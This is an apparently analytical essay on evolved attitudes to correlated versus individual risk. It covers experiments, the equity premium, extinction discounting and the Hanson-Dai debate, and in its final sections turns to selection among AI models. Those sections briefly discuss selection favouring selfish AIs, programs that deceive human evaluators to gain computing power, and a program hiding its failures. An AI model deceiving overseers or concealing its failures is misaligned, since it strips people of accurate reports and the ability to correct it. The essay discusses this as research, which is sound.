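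In *Are humans more averse to aggregate risk?* (2024), Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino prove that people should dislike correlation between their own outcomes and other people's if shared risk lowered population growth, be indifferent to it if shared risk made no difference, and like it if shared risk raised growth. In principle, an experiment could therefore show which population model fits our ancestors. But correlation with a few other people hardly affects the growth of a large type, so a laboratory test has to assume that people apply a rule of thumb from large groups to small ones.

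### One laser for 31 people

Oprea and Robalino adapted a task that Crosetto and Filippin introduced in *The “bomb” risk elicitation task*. As Robson and Robalino describe the new version, a participant stacks up to 50 boxes and a laser fires at a random height. The participant earns a fixed amount per box if the laser misses the stack and nothing if it hits. A stack of 25 boxes survives about half the time, so it earns the equivalent of 12.5 boxes on average, the highest average possible. Anyone who stacks fewer than 25 is avoiding risk.

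Each participant did the task alone and also did one of three social versions.

| Version | How outcomes were linked | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | No other participants | 19.5 boxes on average |
| Choosing for everyone | The participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 others, and all faced the same laser | Less than alone |
| Same laser | The participant saw 30 other stacks but chose only their own, and all faced the same laser | Less than alone |
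| Hanging stack | As in the same-laser version, but the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to lose when others won | Slightly more than alone, but not significantly |

For any given number of boxes, the participant's own odds were the same in every version. Feeling responsible for others might explain why people who chose for everyone were cautious, but not why people were cautious in the same-laser version, where they chose only for themselves. Participants might also have been imitating others. In *Evolutionarily Optimal Risk Aversion* (2026), an experiment on safety decisions, people changed how much risk they would accept when they learned what others had chosen. But participants with hanging stacks also saw 30 other stacks, and they did not become more cautious. The theory predicts that they would take more risk than when alone, but the evidence for that half of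 the prediction is weak.

The effect was also very small. Robson and Robalino describe participants' choices with the utility function x^r, in which relative risk aversion is 1 − r. The average r was 0.738 when people played alone and fell by 0.0118 when they chose for everyone. Relative risk aversion therefore rose from about 0.26 to 0.27, a difference of about a fifth of a box for a typical participant. Robson and Robalino compare the effect to the difference in risk aversion between men and women, but that difference is negligible in at least one standard test. Their review does not give the total number of participants, and Robalino is an author of both the review and the experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

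The experiment can test the direction of the effect, but not whether its size matches the theory. Laboratory earnings are usually too small to affect how many children anyone has, so the theory, strictly applied, predicts that people will be nearly risk-neutral in all four versions. People were cautious even when playing alone, which suggests that they treated the boxes as more important than they were.

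### Experiments with the opposite result

Other experiments on correlated outcomes have had conflicting results. In 2011 Ingrid Rohde and Kirsten Rohde reported that people preferred risks to be independent across individuals, as the theory predicts. But in 2014 Andreas Friedl, Katharina Lima de Miranda and Ulrich Schmidt found that participants were willing to pay significantly more to insure against an individual risk than against one that struck everyone together. If people were especially averse to shared risk, they should have paid more to insure against the shared loss.

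Friedl and colleagues explain their result by social comparison. An uninsured person falls behind everyone else after suffering a loss alone, but not when everyone suffers the same loss. The researchers suggest this could help explain why few people insure against natural disasters.

Experiments on cooperation do not show a strong aversion to shared risk either. In one repeated public goods game, players contributed more to a common project when the game involved risk than when it did not, even if a single draw decided the outcome for everyone. Contributions declined slightly towards the end under shared risk but not under individual risk. Contributions depend on willingness to cooperate as well as attitudes to risk, so this is only indirect evidence.

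### Fairness, envy and lost help

People may care about shared outcomes for reasons unrelated to long-run growth, and some of these reasons would make them prefer shared risk.

| Motive | Preferred kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Wanting everyone to end up with similar amounts | Shared |
| Fear of falling behind others | Shared |
| Enjoyment of getting ahead of others | Individual |
| Reliance on others for help after a loss | Individual |
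| Wish to keep the group as a whole out of hardship | Individual |

A concern for fairness favours shared risk, because individual luck leaves some people with more than others. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) found that most participants adjusted the risks they took because they cared about inequality in the final outcomes. In *Are people inequality averse or just risk averse*, Dinky Daruvala and co-authors asked people to choose between imagined societies and, separately, between lotteries. Most would have given up some income to live in a more equal society. Fairness therefore cannot explain why people in Oprea and Robalino's experiment were more cautious about shared risk, and it may have made their aversion to shared risk look weaker than it was.

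Envy can lead people to prefer shared risk, individual risk or neither. If people simply subtract a fraction of others' earnings from their own, correlation makes no difference, because the average result depends only on average earnings. If falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases, they should prefer shared risk, as in the insurance experiment. If getting ahead matters more, they should prefer individual risk. Nadège Bault, Giorgio Coricelli and Aldo Rustichini found evidence in 2008 that getting ahead matters more. Their participants reacted more strongly to losses than to gains when they gambled alone, but more strongly to gains than to losses when they compared themselves with another player.

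Other research on social comparison also has mixed results. In *Inequality and Risk-Taking*, Mishra and colleagues (2015) gave participants unequal payments for taking part, and those who expected to earn less took more risk in lotteries. Schwerter (2022) also found that people took more risk when a peer earned more. But Linde and Sonnemans (2012) found that people were more cautious when they could at best equal another person's earnings than when they were sure to earn at least as much. These results show that comparison affects risk-taking, but not that it would make people avoid a shared laser.

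Fear of losing others' help fits the laser experiment better. People who pool food get no help when everyone fails at once, so an extra meal is worth more to them when others are poor. This is the condition for correlation aversion. People could learn this aversion from ordinary life, without ancestral selection for the geometric mean. The participants probably did not expect the others to help them after a lost round, so this explanation also works only if they carried a habit into the laboratory.

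An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by letting some groups transfer money after the laser fires. If people avoid shared risk because they fear losing help, they should avoid it most when transfers are possible. An inherited aversion to shared risk itself should remain even among strangers who can never help one another.

### Dread and the size of the group

People fear disasters that kill many at once more than their own risk of death would justify, possibly because they inherited an aversion to such disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused 1,595 extra road deaths and considered it a misjudgement of the risks. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) proposes that such a reaction could have been adaptive in an ancestral environment.

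In their model, a disaster kills a proportion p of the carriers of a gene. Its effect on the gene's long-run growth is larger than the effect of the same average number of individual deaths by a factor of

−ln(1 − p)/p.

The factor is 1.05 if a tenth of carriers die, 1.5 if 60 per cent die and 3.6 if 97 per cent die.

McNamara and colleagues also consider a journey that people can make separately by car or together on a single plane. If each driver has a four-in-a-million chance of dying and the plane has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, selection favours a type in which three quarters of members fly and one quarter drive. Driving is four times as dangerous for the individual, but the drivers keep the type from dying out if the plane crashes.

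This does not justify avoiding planes in a modern country. The 2001 attacks killed about one American in 100,000, and the factor is practically 1 for a proportion that small. McNamara and colleagues accept that avoiding planes makes evolutionary sense only for someone travelling with a large share of their close kin. They argue that people rely on feelings that evolved in other conditions. But people also tend to fear hazards that are unfamiliar or outside their control, so strong reactions to terrorism are not clear evidence of a special aversion to shared deaths.

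The same difficulty affects the laser experiment. Its groups of 31 were about as large as a typical hunter-gatherer band, so a rule of thumb would more plausibly apply. But carriers of a rare gene are usually relatives, and the participants were not chosen for being related. McNamara and colleagues add that if people move often between bands, a risk that strikes one band acts more like an individual risk, because many carriers live elsewhere. It remains a shared risk only if it affects other bands too, as regional weather does. Selection may therefore have favoured caution about droughts but not about every misfortune that a band suffered together.

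### Why shares earn so much more than safe assets

Shares expose many investors to the same losses, so the stock market might reveal a stronger aversion to shared risk than small laboratory games do. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out that the return on shares was too high for standard economic models to explain. According to *Economic events and the volatility of government bill rates*, American shares returned an average of 6.98 per cent a year between 1889 and 1978, while safe assets returned 0.8 per cent. The difference of 6.18 percentage points is called the equity premium.

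Some premium is expected even if people have no special aversion to shared risk. Investors can reduce individual risks by holding many different assets, but somebody has to bear a fall in the whole market. In one laboratory market, the price of an asset matched its expected payout when there was no shared risk and fell below it when there was. The puzzle is the size of the premium. In the simplest model, the premium is roughly relative risk aversion times the variance of consumption growth. In Mehra and Prescott's data, annual growth in consumption per person had a standard deviation of about 3.6 per cent, so even a relative risk aversion of 10 gives a premium of only about 1.3 percentage points.

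Robson and Orr (2021) argue in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* that evolution may help explain the puzzle. Economists often estimate risk aversion from choices outside the stock market. If people are more averse to shared risk than to individual risk, these estimates will understate their aversion to the risk of owning stocks, and people will hold fewer stocks than the estimates imply. Robson and Orr apply this idea to a single investment decision and to a model in which people also choose when to spend.

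The timing of spending matters because standard models usually use one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. If that number is high enough to explain the equity premium, people in the model are so eager to spend their future income now that safe interest rates should be much higher than they are. The investors in Robson and Orr's model avoid shares but still make reasonable choices over time.

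A rough calculation shows how much an aversion to shared risk could contribute. A common approximation for the share of wealth that an investor should put into the stock market is

premium / (relative risk aversion × variance of returns).

The standard deviation of annual share returns was about 16.5 per cent in Mehra and Prescott's data. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 should therefore put 113 per cent of their wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 13 per cent. If their aversion to shared risk is 3, they should put in only 75 per cent. But the increase in risk aversion in the laser experiment, about 0.012, would lower the proportion only from 113 to 112 per cent. Larger groups and stakes might produce a stronger reaction, but the experiment does not show that they do.

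Robson's criterion also limits the possible increase. If ψ(x) is the average number of offspring from an amount x of resources, then

aversion to shared risk = aversion to individual risk + xψ′(x)/ψ(x).

The last term is the percentage increase in offspring from 1 per cent more resources. If offspring rise in proportion to resources or more slowly, the term adds at most 1 to relative risk aversion. To raise relative risk aversion from 2 to 10, an extra 1 per cent of resources would have to produce 8 per cent more offspring. This is possible just above a fertility threshold, where Robson and Samuelson found that selection can favour arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risk. Investors today are rarely near such a threshold, so this could explain strong risk aversion in them only if they apply an attitude that evolved in harsher times to their savings.

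Economists have several other explanations, most of which do not require an evolved attitude to shared risk. Thomas Rietz proposed that investors fear rare economic disasters. Robert Barro later collected evidence on falls of at least 15 per cent in national income per person. Critics object that early versions of this theory treated disasters as sudden jumps and paid too little attention to economic growth. *Discounting in economic evaluation of healthcare interventions* notes that housing has also earned high premiums, which makes explanations based on disasters or recessions less convincing.

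*Myopic loss aversion and the equity premium puzzle* combines loss aversion with frequent checking of investments to explain the equity premium. Given the average return and variability in Mehra and Prescott's data, shares would lose value in roughly 36 per cent of single years but only about 5 per cent of 20-year periods, so someone who checks every year sees many more losses than someone who waits. The study finds that the premium is consistent with the usual estimates of prospect theory if investors evaluate their portfolios once a year. This explanation does not depend on whether other people lose money at the same time.

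Individual risk may also contribute to the premium. Carvajal and Zhou (2023), in *Idiosyncratic risk and the equity premium*, trace this idea to Gregory Mankiw's 1986 model, in which people cannot insure against personal losses. If a recession leaves a few people without jobs instead of lowering everyone's income slightly, shares are especially unattractive because they lose value just when people risk losing their wages. Mehra and Prescott (2003) also review explanations based on spending habits, limits on borrowing, taxes and the ease of selling assets.

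Grant and Johnstone (2025) argue that investors reasonably hold fewer shares because they do not know the true odds, and that this caution raises returns. Their explanation may overlap with the evolutionary one, because all investors share uncertainty about the market's long-run prospects. Sadowski and Sarver (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, associate unknown odds with shared uncertainty and known odds with individual risk. On this view, the common dislike of unknown odds could be an evolved response to shared risk. But people may also avoid unknown odds because they fear someone better informed will take advantage of them.

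Attitudes to shared risk can also change within a lifetime. *Risk-Taking Adaptation to Macroeconomic Experiences* (Levin and Vidart, 2019) compared measured risk aversion in Indonesia and Mexico with the history of economic growth in each person's state. People who had lived through more volatile growth were more risk-averse. This supports the idea that shared shocks make people cautious, but through experience rather than inheritance. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the equity premium alone, because they all predict that investors will demand a high return on shares.

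### Mortality, extinction and impatience

Shared risk could also affect how much people value the future. Robson and Samuelson showed that shared deaths can make people more impatient than individual deaths do, but in their model some of the population survives. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, consider human extinction instead. Their study is theoretical and has no data on whether people who fear extinction are more impatient.

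Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from individual causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. For someone who cares only about their own life, the two risks are equally good reasons to prefer rewards now, and each year of delay multiplies a reward's value by (1 − m)(1 − M). For someone who cares equally about all members of a family line of constant size, the factor is 1 − M, because births replace the dead. The factor for a gene is between these two, because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes and so only partly replaces the parent.

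The table shows the yearly discount rates if m starts at 2 per cent and M at 0.1 per cent, with each birth replacing about half the gene copies lost in a death.

| Whose future counts | Starting rate | If individual mortality rises to 4% | If extinction risk rises to 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's | 2.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| A gene's | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| A family line's | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

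Extinction risk therefore raises impatience at least as much as individual mortality does, and more if people care about their descendants. This assumes that birth rates rise to offset the extra deaths. If birth rates stayed the same, higher individual mortality would shrink the family line and raise its discount rate about as much as higher extinction risk does.

The relevant risk in the model is the one people believe they face, and these beliefs are hard to measure. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of 33 per cent a year in experiments, compared with about 5 per cent in models of whole economies. Both rates are far above most people's yearly risk of dying, so other causes of impatience could easily hide the effect of extinction risk.

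Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe that advanced AI, climate change or pandemics could cause extinction, they may care less about the future and so invest less in preventing extinction. This is plausible for measures that leave most of the danger in place. If every year of human survival has the same value, permanently cutting the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about 11 expected years when the risk starts at 1 per cent, but fewer than three when it starts at 2 per cent.

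The conclusion reverses for a measure that removes nearly all the danger. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent adds about 900 expected years if the starting risk is 1 per cent and about 950 if it is 2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner allow for a similar exception when people believe a measure will succeed, because the lower expected risk would then make them more patient.

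## The dispute over the risk attitudes of future lineages, 1997–2021

Most research on inherited attitudes to risk concerns the conditions in which people's ancestors lived. On 15 April 1997, in a mailing-list post titled *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) asked how selection would change the preferences of future descendants. He answered that they would be "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

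The claims about risk aversion, patience and accurate beliefs came from a 1992 article on investors by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. The point about sex came from Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so in a stable population selection favours valuing the future half as much with each generation. If generations last 30 years, that is a discount rate of about 2.3 per cent a year. Asexual parents pass on all their genes, so selection favours longer planning. Hanson expected asexual reproduction to win out once descendants had other ways of exchanging information.

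Later that day Hanson cited Robson's 1996 article and corrected the prediction, so that it forecast strong risk aversion only for shared risks. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague.

### A prize of limited size

Hanson returned to the subject on 5 December 2008 in a blog post, *Evolved Desires*. He assumed that no single power will control the future, so lineages will go on competing and selection will continue. A lineage's success depends on its total number of descendants, not on which members produce them. Its members should therefore be terrified of global catastrophe, only mildly concerned about car accidents, and indifferent to contests in which one member of the lineage gains what another loses. Hanson predicted that they would have logarithmic preferences about risks that strike the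 whole lineage.

The post quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who disagreed. Shulman expected successful lineages to value resources almost linearly, so that a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything within reach would be worth about as much as a guaranteed hundredth of it. The usual argument against such gambles is that a lineage that repeatedly risks extinction will eventually die out. Shulman replied that this argument requires infinitely many gambles, while the reachable universe is finite and there is a limit to what a lineage can win.

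A race for a limited prize shows that this can matter. Suppose the prize can support a million times a lineage's present numbers, and the first lineage to reach that size keeps it. A cautious lineage doubles every period and needs 20 periods to get there. A bold one quadruples every period, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction each time, and needs 10. The bold lineage has a 90 per cent chance of surviving those 10 periods and winning. It can then stop gambling, because it has nothing left to gain. A lineage with logarithmic preferences would refuse any risk of extinction and would usually lose this race.

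But a finite prize doesn't always favour linear preferences. A lineage with linear preferences would give up a guaranteed hundredth of the universe for a 2 per cent chance of all of it. The gamble doubles its expected share but has a 98 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. If the contest happens only once, there is no long run in which one attitude could outgrow the others, so the theorems about long-run growth don't show which attitude selection favours.

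Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many occasions in the next trillion years when a lineage could die out. Even if everyone knew that a particular battle was the last, there could have been no earlier last battles to select for a special attitude towards it. A lineage that worked out its long-term preferences from its short-term ones would therefore extend the logarithmic rule to all time scales. This is a reasonable guess about how creatures generalise, but it is not an argument from selection. By the same reasoning, selection could not have favoured caution in last battles either.

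### 3,000 periods of the same gamble

Hanson also had a mathematical argument that a lineage's attitude to its final success hardly matters. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the factors by which its numbers grow in successive periods, U its preferences over the final total, and u its preferences over growth in one period. Hanson wrote

U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N)

and claimed that for a wide range of U, u approaches the logarithm as the number of periods N becomes large, provided the periods are not perfectly correlated.

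The computer engineer Wei Dai tested this with an asexual species that cares only about its expected final numbers. In each of 3,000 periods, a creature can have 100 offspring for certain or take an even chance of one or 1,000. All who gamble in a period get the same result, and the periods are independent. The average base-10 logarithm of the number of offspring is 2 for the sure option and 1.5 for the gamble, so a creature with logarithmic preferences always takes the sure 100, even though gambling every time gives a higher expected population.

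The table compares two lineages of equal starting size, one that always gambles and one that never does.

| Periods | Gamblers' expected population, relative to the cautious lineage | Chance that the gamblers are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 50% |
| 3 | 125 times | 12.5% |
| 40 | about 10²⁸ times | 2% |
| 300 | about 10²¹⁰ times | 2 in a billion |
| 3,000 | about 10²⁰⁹⁸ times | less than 1 in 10⁷⁵ |

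The gamblers need more than 2,000 good periods out of 3,000 to finish ahead of the cautious lineage. They can expect 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 27. With exactly 1,500, they would number 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ per founder, compared with 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ for the cautious lineage. Nearly all of their expected population comes from histories with at most ten bad periods, whose combined probability is about one in 10⁸⁷⁵.

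The example refutes Hanson's formula. When periods are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. A creature that wants the largest expected final population should therefore choose the option with the highest arithmetic mean in every period, however many periods there are, and its preferences never become logarithmic. The formula also fails for a creature that values the square root of its final population. That creature would gamble every time too, because the average square root is 16.3 for the gamble and 10 for the sure option.

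The example does not refute Hanson's other claim. Dai agreed that the cautious lineage will almost certainly be larger in the end, as Sinn's proof implies, and that selection favours logarithmic preferences in that sense. Physical limits make little difference to this result. After 40 periods the cautious lineage would have about as many members as there are atoms in the observable universe, and by then the gamblers would be ahead only 2 per cent of the time.

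How a lineage should gamble also depends on what it values linearly. Dai's creatures value their numbers, while Shulman's value their share of a fixed total. Suppose the two lineages eventually divide the universe in proportion to their numbers. A lineage that gambles 3,000 times can then expect a share of less than one in 10⁷⁵, so creatures who care about their share should not gamble every time. They could still do better than always playing safe if, like a hungry bird near dusk, they gambled only until they passed a threshold, in this case the numbers of a rival that never gambles. They would then have a 62 per cent chance of ending up with 91 per cent of the universe, an expected share of 56 per cent. This works only if the rival does not respond, but it shows that even a linear preference over final shares need not lead to the same attitude to risk in every period.

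### Lineages that spread out

Dai also objected to Hanson and Sinn's assumption that a lineage's risks stay perfectly correlated however large it grows. As a lineage grows, its members can spread to different parts of the world or live in different ways, so the same misfortune is less likely to strike them all.

In Dai's example, the ranking reverses if the gamblers divide themselves equally between just two regions with independent luck in every period. Their long-run growth factor then rises from 32 to 126, which is more than the sure 100. With four regions it is 330.

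Dai also considered a lineage that splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, after which each part has its own luck. The number of independent draws therefore grows with the lineage. The parts then behave like individuals with separate luck, and selection favours the highest arithmetic mean.

Dai could think of only one kind of ancestral danger against which a lineage could not spread its risk by growing, an event such as a supernova or an asteroid strike that killed everyone, and caution would not have helped against that. This goes too far, because many disasters are larger than a car accident but smaller than extinction. A drought or an epidemic can kill most of a lineage across a whole continent, and stored food or scattered settlements can save some of it. Growth can even create shared risk. Another participant pointed out that parasites spread faster in dense populations whose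 members are alike. Similarly, a lineage of identical copies could carry one flaw into every region it settled.

Hanson replied that economists already distinguish correlated from uncorrelated risks and agree that near-neutrality is right for uncorrelated ones. Any risk can be split into a correlated and an uncorrelated part, and preferences can treat the two differently. The open question was how selection shapes attitudes to the correlated part, and a model of perfectly correlated risk was the natural way to study it.

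Dai accepted the distinction but thought that it undermined the idea of an evolved utility function. Suppose the gamble on one or 1,000 offspring is shared in odd periods and individual in even ones. Over each pair of periods, three rules of behaviour give these typical growth factors:

| Rule | Growth over two periods |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure 100 | 10,000 |
| Always gamble | about 15,800 |
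| Gamble only when the risk is individual | about 50,000 |

The best rule looks like logarithmic utility in odd periods and linear utility in even ones. In life the degree of correlation changes unpredictably, so each creature's utility function would have to change with its estimate of the correlation. Dai considered this an abuse of the concept of a utility function. Investors, by comparison, have a single utility function for their whole income, and their attitude to each investment follows from how it affects that income. Dai concluded that selection favours behavioural strategies rather than utility functions, which might also explain why people do not seem to have direct preferences about how many descendants they have.

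Hanson and Dai disagree less on this point than they appear to. Robson's criterion treats shared and individual risk differently, as Hanson proposed, but no utility function over a creature's own offspring can reproduce that criterion, which supports Dai.

### Selection by wealth

Hanson's prediction of 1997 rested partly on a different process, in which investors gain and lose wealth without having descendants. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarise their 1992 result that a market selects investors by the expected growth rate of their share of total wealth. If one investor's rule gives a higher rate than all the others, that investor eventually owns everything. The winning rule is to save at least as large a proportion of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among assets according to their true probabilities of paying. An investor with logarithmic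 utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would follow this rule.

Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) shows how this works with two assets, one that pays in state A and one that pays in state B. Suppose A occurs 70 per cent of the time. One investor puts 70 per cent of savings into the first asset, another puts in 90 per cent, and both save at the same rate. Whatever the prices, the first investor's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.7/0.9 when A occurs and by 0.3/0.1 when B occurs. This ratio grows on average by about 17 per cent a period, so after 50 periods the first investor is typically about 2,200 times as rich. The arithmetic is the same as in probability matching, except that it applies to money rather than offspring.

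A dispute among financial economists closely resembles the one between Hanson and Dai. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors could come to dominate a market as a group, because a few of them would become rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley replied that this holds only if the number of investors is infinite from the start. With any finite number, the group's share of wealth eventually vanishes. For example, if a thousand investors each independently double or halve their money every period, their total wealth keeps up with its expected value for roughly 36 periods. With a million investors, it does so for only about twice as long. Unlike a fixed group of investors, a lineage can escape this limit if it keeps dividing into independent parts.

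Later research gives less support to the risk-averse part of Hanson's prediction. Blume and Easley report that attitudes to risk do not affect which investors survive if people can trade claims on every possible event and total resources stay within fixed bounds. Survival then depends on an index,

ln β − I,

where β is the weight an investor gives to next period relative to this one, and I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. If A occurs 70 per cent of the time, someone who believes the figure is 60 per cent but has a β of 0.98 will outlast someone with correct beliefs and a β of 0.95.

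The 1992 result comes from comparing fixed rules for saving and investing. In the later models, investors choose how much to save based on prices, and risk aversion no longer affects survival. If the economy grows without limit, the shape of the utility function matters again and, other things equal, investors whose utility flattens more slowly have the advantage. Blume and Easley explain that this would happen even in an economy without risk, because people who value extra consumption much less as they get richer have less reason to save for a richer future. Research on markets therefore supports patience and accurate beliefs more firmly than it supports logarithmic caution.

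### Descendants who know what they want

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicted that with enough further evolution, descendants would consciously and simply value having more descendants. People now have a jumble of habits and desires that once served reproduction, but an explicit goal would be a better guide in varied and changing environments. Hanson called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions they knew of, and thought it applied to both biological and artificial descendants. A world government that controlled reproduction would not prevent it, because selection would then favour those who gained influence over the government. The only way Hanson saw to avoid this was to stop evolution almost entirely, which seemed to sacrifice too much.

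The post mentions attitudes to correlated risk only as one of several "details", but this detail would matter more to such descendants than to creatures guided by habit. If they understood their goal as the largest expected number of descendants, they would take Dai's shared gamble every time, and a more cautious lineage would almost certainly outnumber them. To keep up, they would need a goal closer to long-run growth or to success relative to rivals.

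A reader of the post raised a different difficulty, that most future agents might care mainly about copying themselves while a smaller number who cared about holding territory owned most resources. Selection by numbers could then favour a different attitude to risk from selection by wealth.

Hanson partly changed position in *More On Evolved Values*. Descendants might know in one part of their minds that they want long-term influence, but the part that presents them to others would have reason to profess other values, such as those that show which allies they support. Their public values might therefore be closer to present human ones than he had expected. Those values would also be poor evidence of which gambles a lineage would take.

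## AI copies, correlated failure and selection, 2023–2026

Hanson expected selection to shape artificial descendants as well as biological ones. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this would happen soon. Companies and armed forces compete by deploying whichever AI systems serve them best, and he expected this competition to favour selfish systems. His argument relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, they pass on some of their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. The page *evolutionary pressures* in the textbook AI Safety Book concludes that AI development probably meets these conditions. For example, models differ because their markets differ, and new models keep traits of old ones because developers copy them or train on their behaviour.

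Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that meeting the minimum conditions for Darwinian evolution is not enough to make AIs selfish. They treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, with a process becoming less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Developers choose which models to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and both can favour docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AIs, but they agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be dangerous.

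This dispute matters less for attitudes to risk. The arithmetic of shared and individual risk applies whenever some inherited rules of behaviour multiply faster than others, whether through a breeder's choices or blind competition. But a breeder can also choose an attitude to risk directly, and it may differ from the one that would otherwise have spread.

### AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a stage at which AI programs write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which is the program's fitness. Each generation multiplies a lineage's size by the average fitness of its programs. The lineage's long-run growth, which Harris calls the lineage exponent, is therefore the geometric mean, over generations, of the arithmetic mean fitness within each generation.

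A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to its lineage exponent. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the differences halve with each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1 but an exponent of 2, because fitness along its fittest line of descent approaches 2. Every program off that line has a lower exponent, so its descendants' share of the population shrinks to zero.

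The lineage exponent combines the two kinds of average in the same order as Robson's criterion for mixed risks. However, each program in Harris's model has a fixed fitness, so no good or bad years affect all programs together, and Harris derives no attitude to risk. If the fitness of all programs also depended on a common environment, shared variation would lower the exponent, just as it lowers the value of Robson's criterion. Neither Harris nor Robson draws this inference, which comes from combining their models.

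Harris also shows that a lineage can get steadily worse if every program designs only one successor. Fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of unchanging copies of itself. But if people judge programs by impression, and deceiving them adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective tests. The same reasoning suggests, though Harris does not discuss it, that a program able to hide its failures could gamble without losing fitness when the gambles went wrong.

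### What counts as a type

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. An instance is one running copy of them. Most instances today leave no descendants. When one fails, its user starts another from the same weights, and the failure doesn't change the next instance unless the developer trains on it. Instances with the same weights are therefore more like members of a type than like parents and children. Things other than weights can also multiply.

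| What multiplies | How it grows | An event that would strike all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Users run more instances | Somebody discovers a serious flaw in the weights |
| A model family | The developer trains more successors with the same data and methods | The shared training data turn out to contain an error |
| A firm | Revenue and investment rise | The firm loses a lawsuit or its licence |

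The same risk can be shared at one level and individual at another. A flaw in one model affects all its instances, but only one firm among many. If models from many firms share a habit, such as guessing when unsure, their separate failures may partly average out across the industry, and the habit could spread even though it sometimes ruins a model.

### A policy that triples or collapses

Suppose customers decide every quarter how many instances of an AI to run. Under a safe policy, the AI declines tasks it might get badly wrong, and the number of instances grows by a factor of 1.5 each quarter. Under a risky policy, the AI attempts every task. Each quarter, there is a 60 per cent chance that this goes well and the number of instances triples. Otherwise, customers lose confidence and the number falls to a fifth of what it was.

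If each instance's outcome is independent, the risky policy multiplies a large number of instances by 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88 per quarter. After ten quarters there are about 550 instances for every one at the start, compared with 58 under the safe policy. If all instances share the same outcome each quarter, the risky policy's long-run growth factor is 3^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 1.02 per quarter. Its chance of being ahead of the safe policy is then 17 per cent after ten quarters and about 1 per cent after 50.

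Most real cases would fall between fully shared and fully individual risk. In the next table, each instance follows the common draw with some probability and otherwise gets its own independent draw.

| Chance that an instance follows the common draw | Growth factor of the risky policy | Growth factor of the safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 1.50 |
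| 75% | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 1.50 |

The risky policy outgrows the safe one until about three quarters of outcomes follow the common draw, so identical weights alone do not make selection favour caution. Spreading over different models also helps the risky policy, as Dai argued for lineages that spread to new regions. If the risky policy divides its instances equally every three months between two models with independent draws, it grows by a factor of 1.44. With three models the factor is 1.62, which is higher than the safe policy's.

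A developer with only one shared draw could still do better than by using the safe policy for every instance. Growth is highest, at about 1.56 per quarter, if 29 per cent of instances follow the risky policy and the rest follow the safe one. This mix is the software equivalent of coin-flipping in Cooper's rabbits, and it works only if the developer restores the proportions each quarter.

All these figures assume a new draw every quarter, which suits recurring hazards such as new kinds of cyberattack or sudden changes in what customers want. A permanent flaw is drawn only once. If that draw gives the risky policy a 60 per cent chance of tripling its instances every quarter and a 40 per cent chance of shrinking to a fifth every quarter, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will outnumber the safe policy by more than 1,000 to one after ten quarters. The geometric mean does not predict the winner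 in this case, because no later bad draw can reverse the lead.

These calculations apply Robson's criterion to invented numbers. The works on AI evolution discussed here do not make this argument, and they contain no measured growth factors for cautious and risky AI policies.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Identical copies don't necessarily fail together, because they receive different tasks and their output is usually partly random. If a model gets 2 per cent of tasks wrong and the errors are scattered among its customers, most of the risk is individual. But uncertainty about the failure rate itself is common to all the copies, just as it is common to all patients given Sadowski and Sarver's untested medical treatment.

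Errors can also coincide across different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more similar among models that shared a developer or architecture, and also among larger and more accurate models, even from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow.

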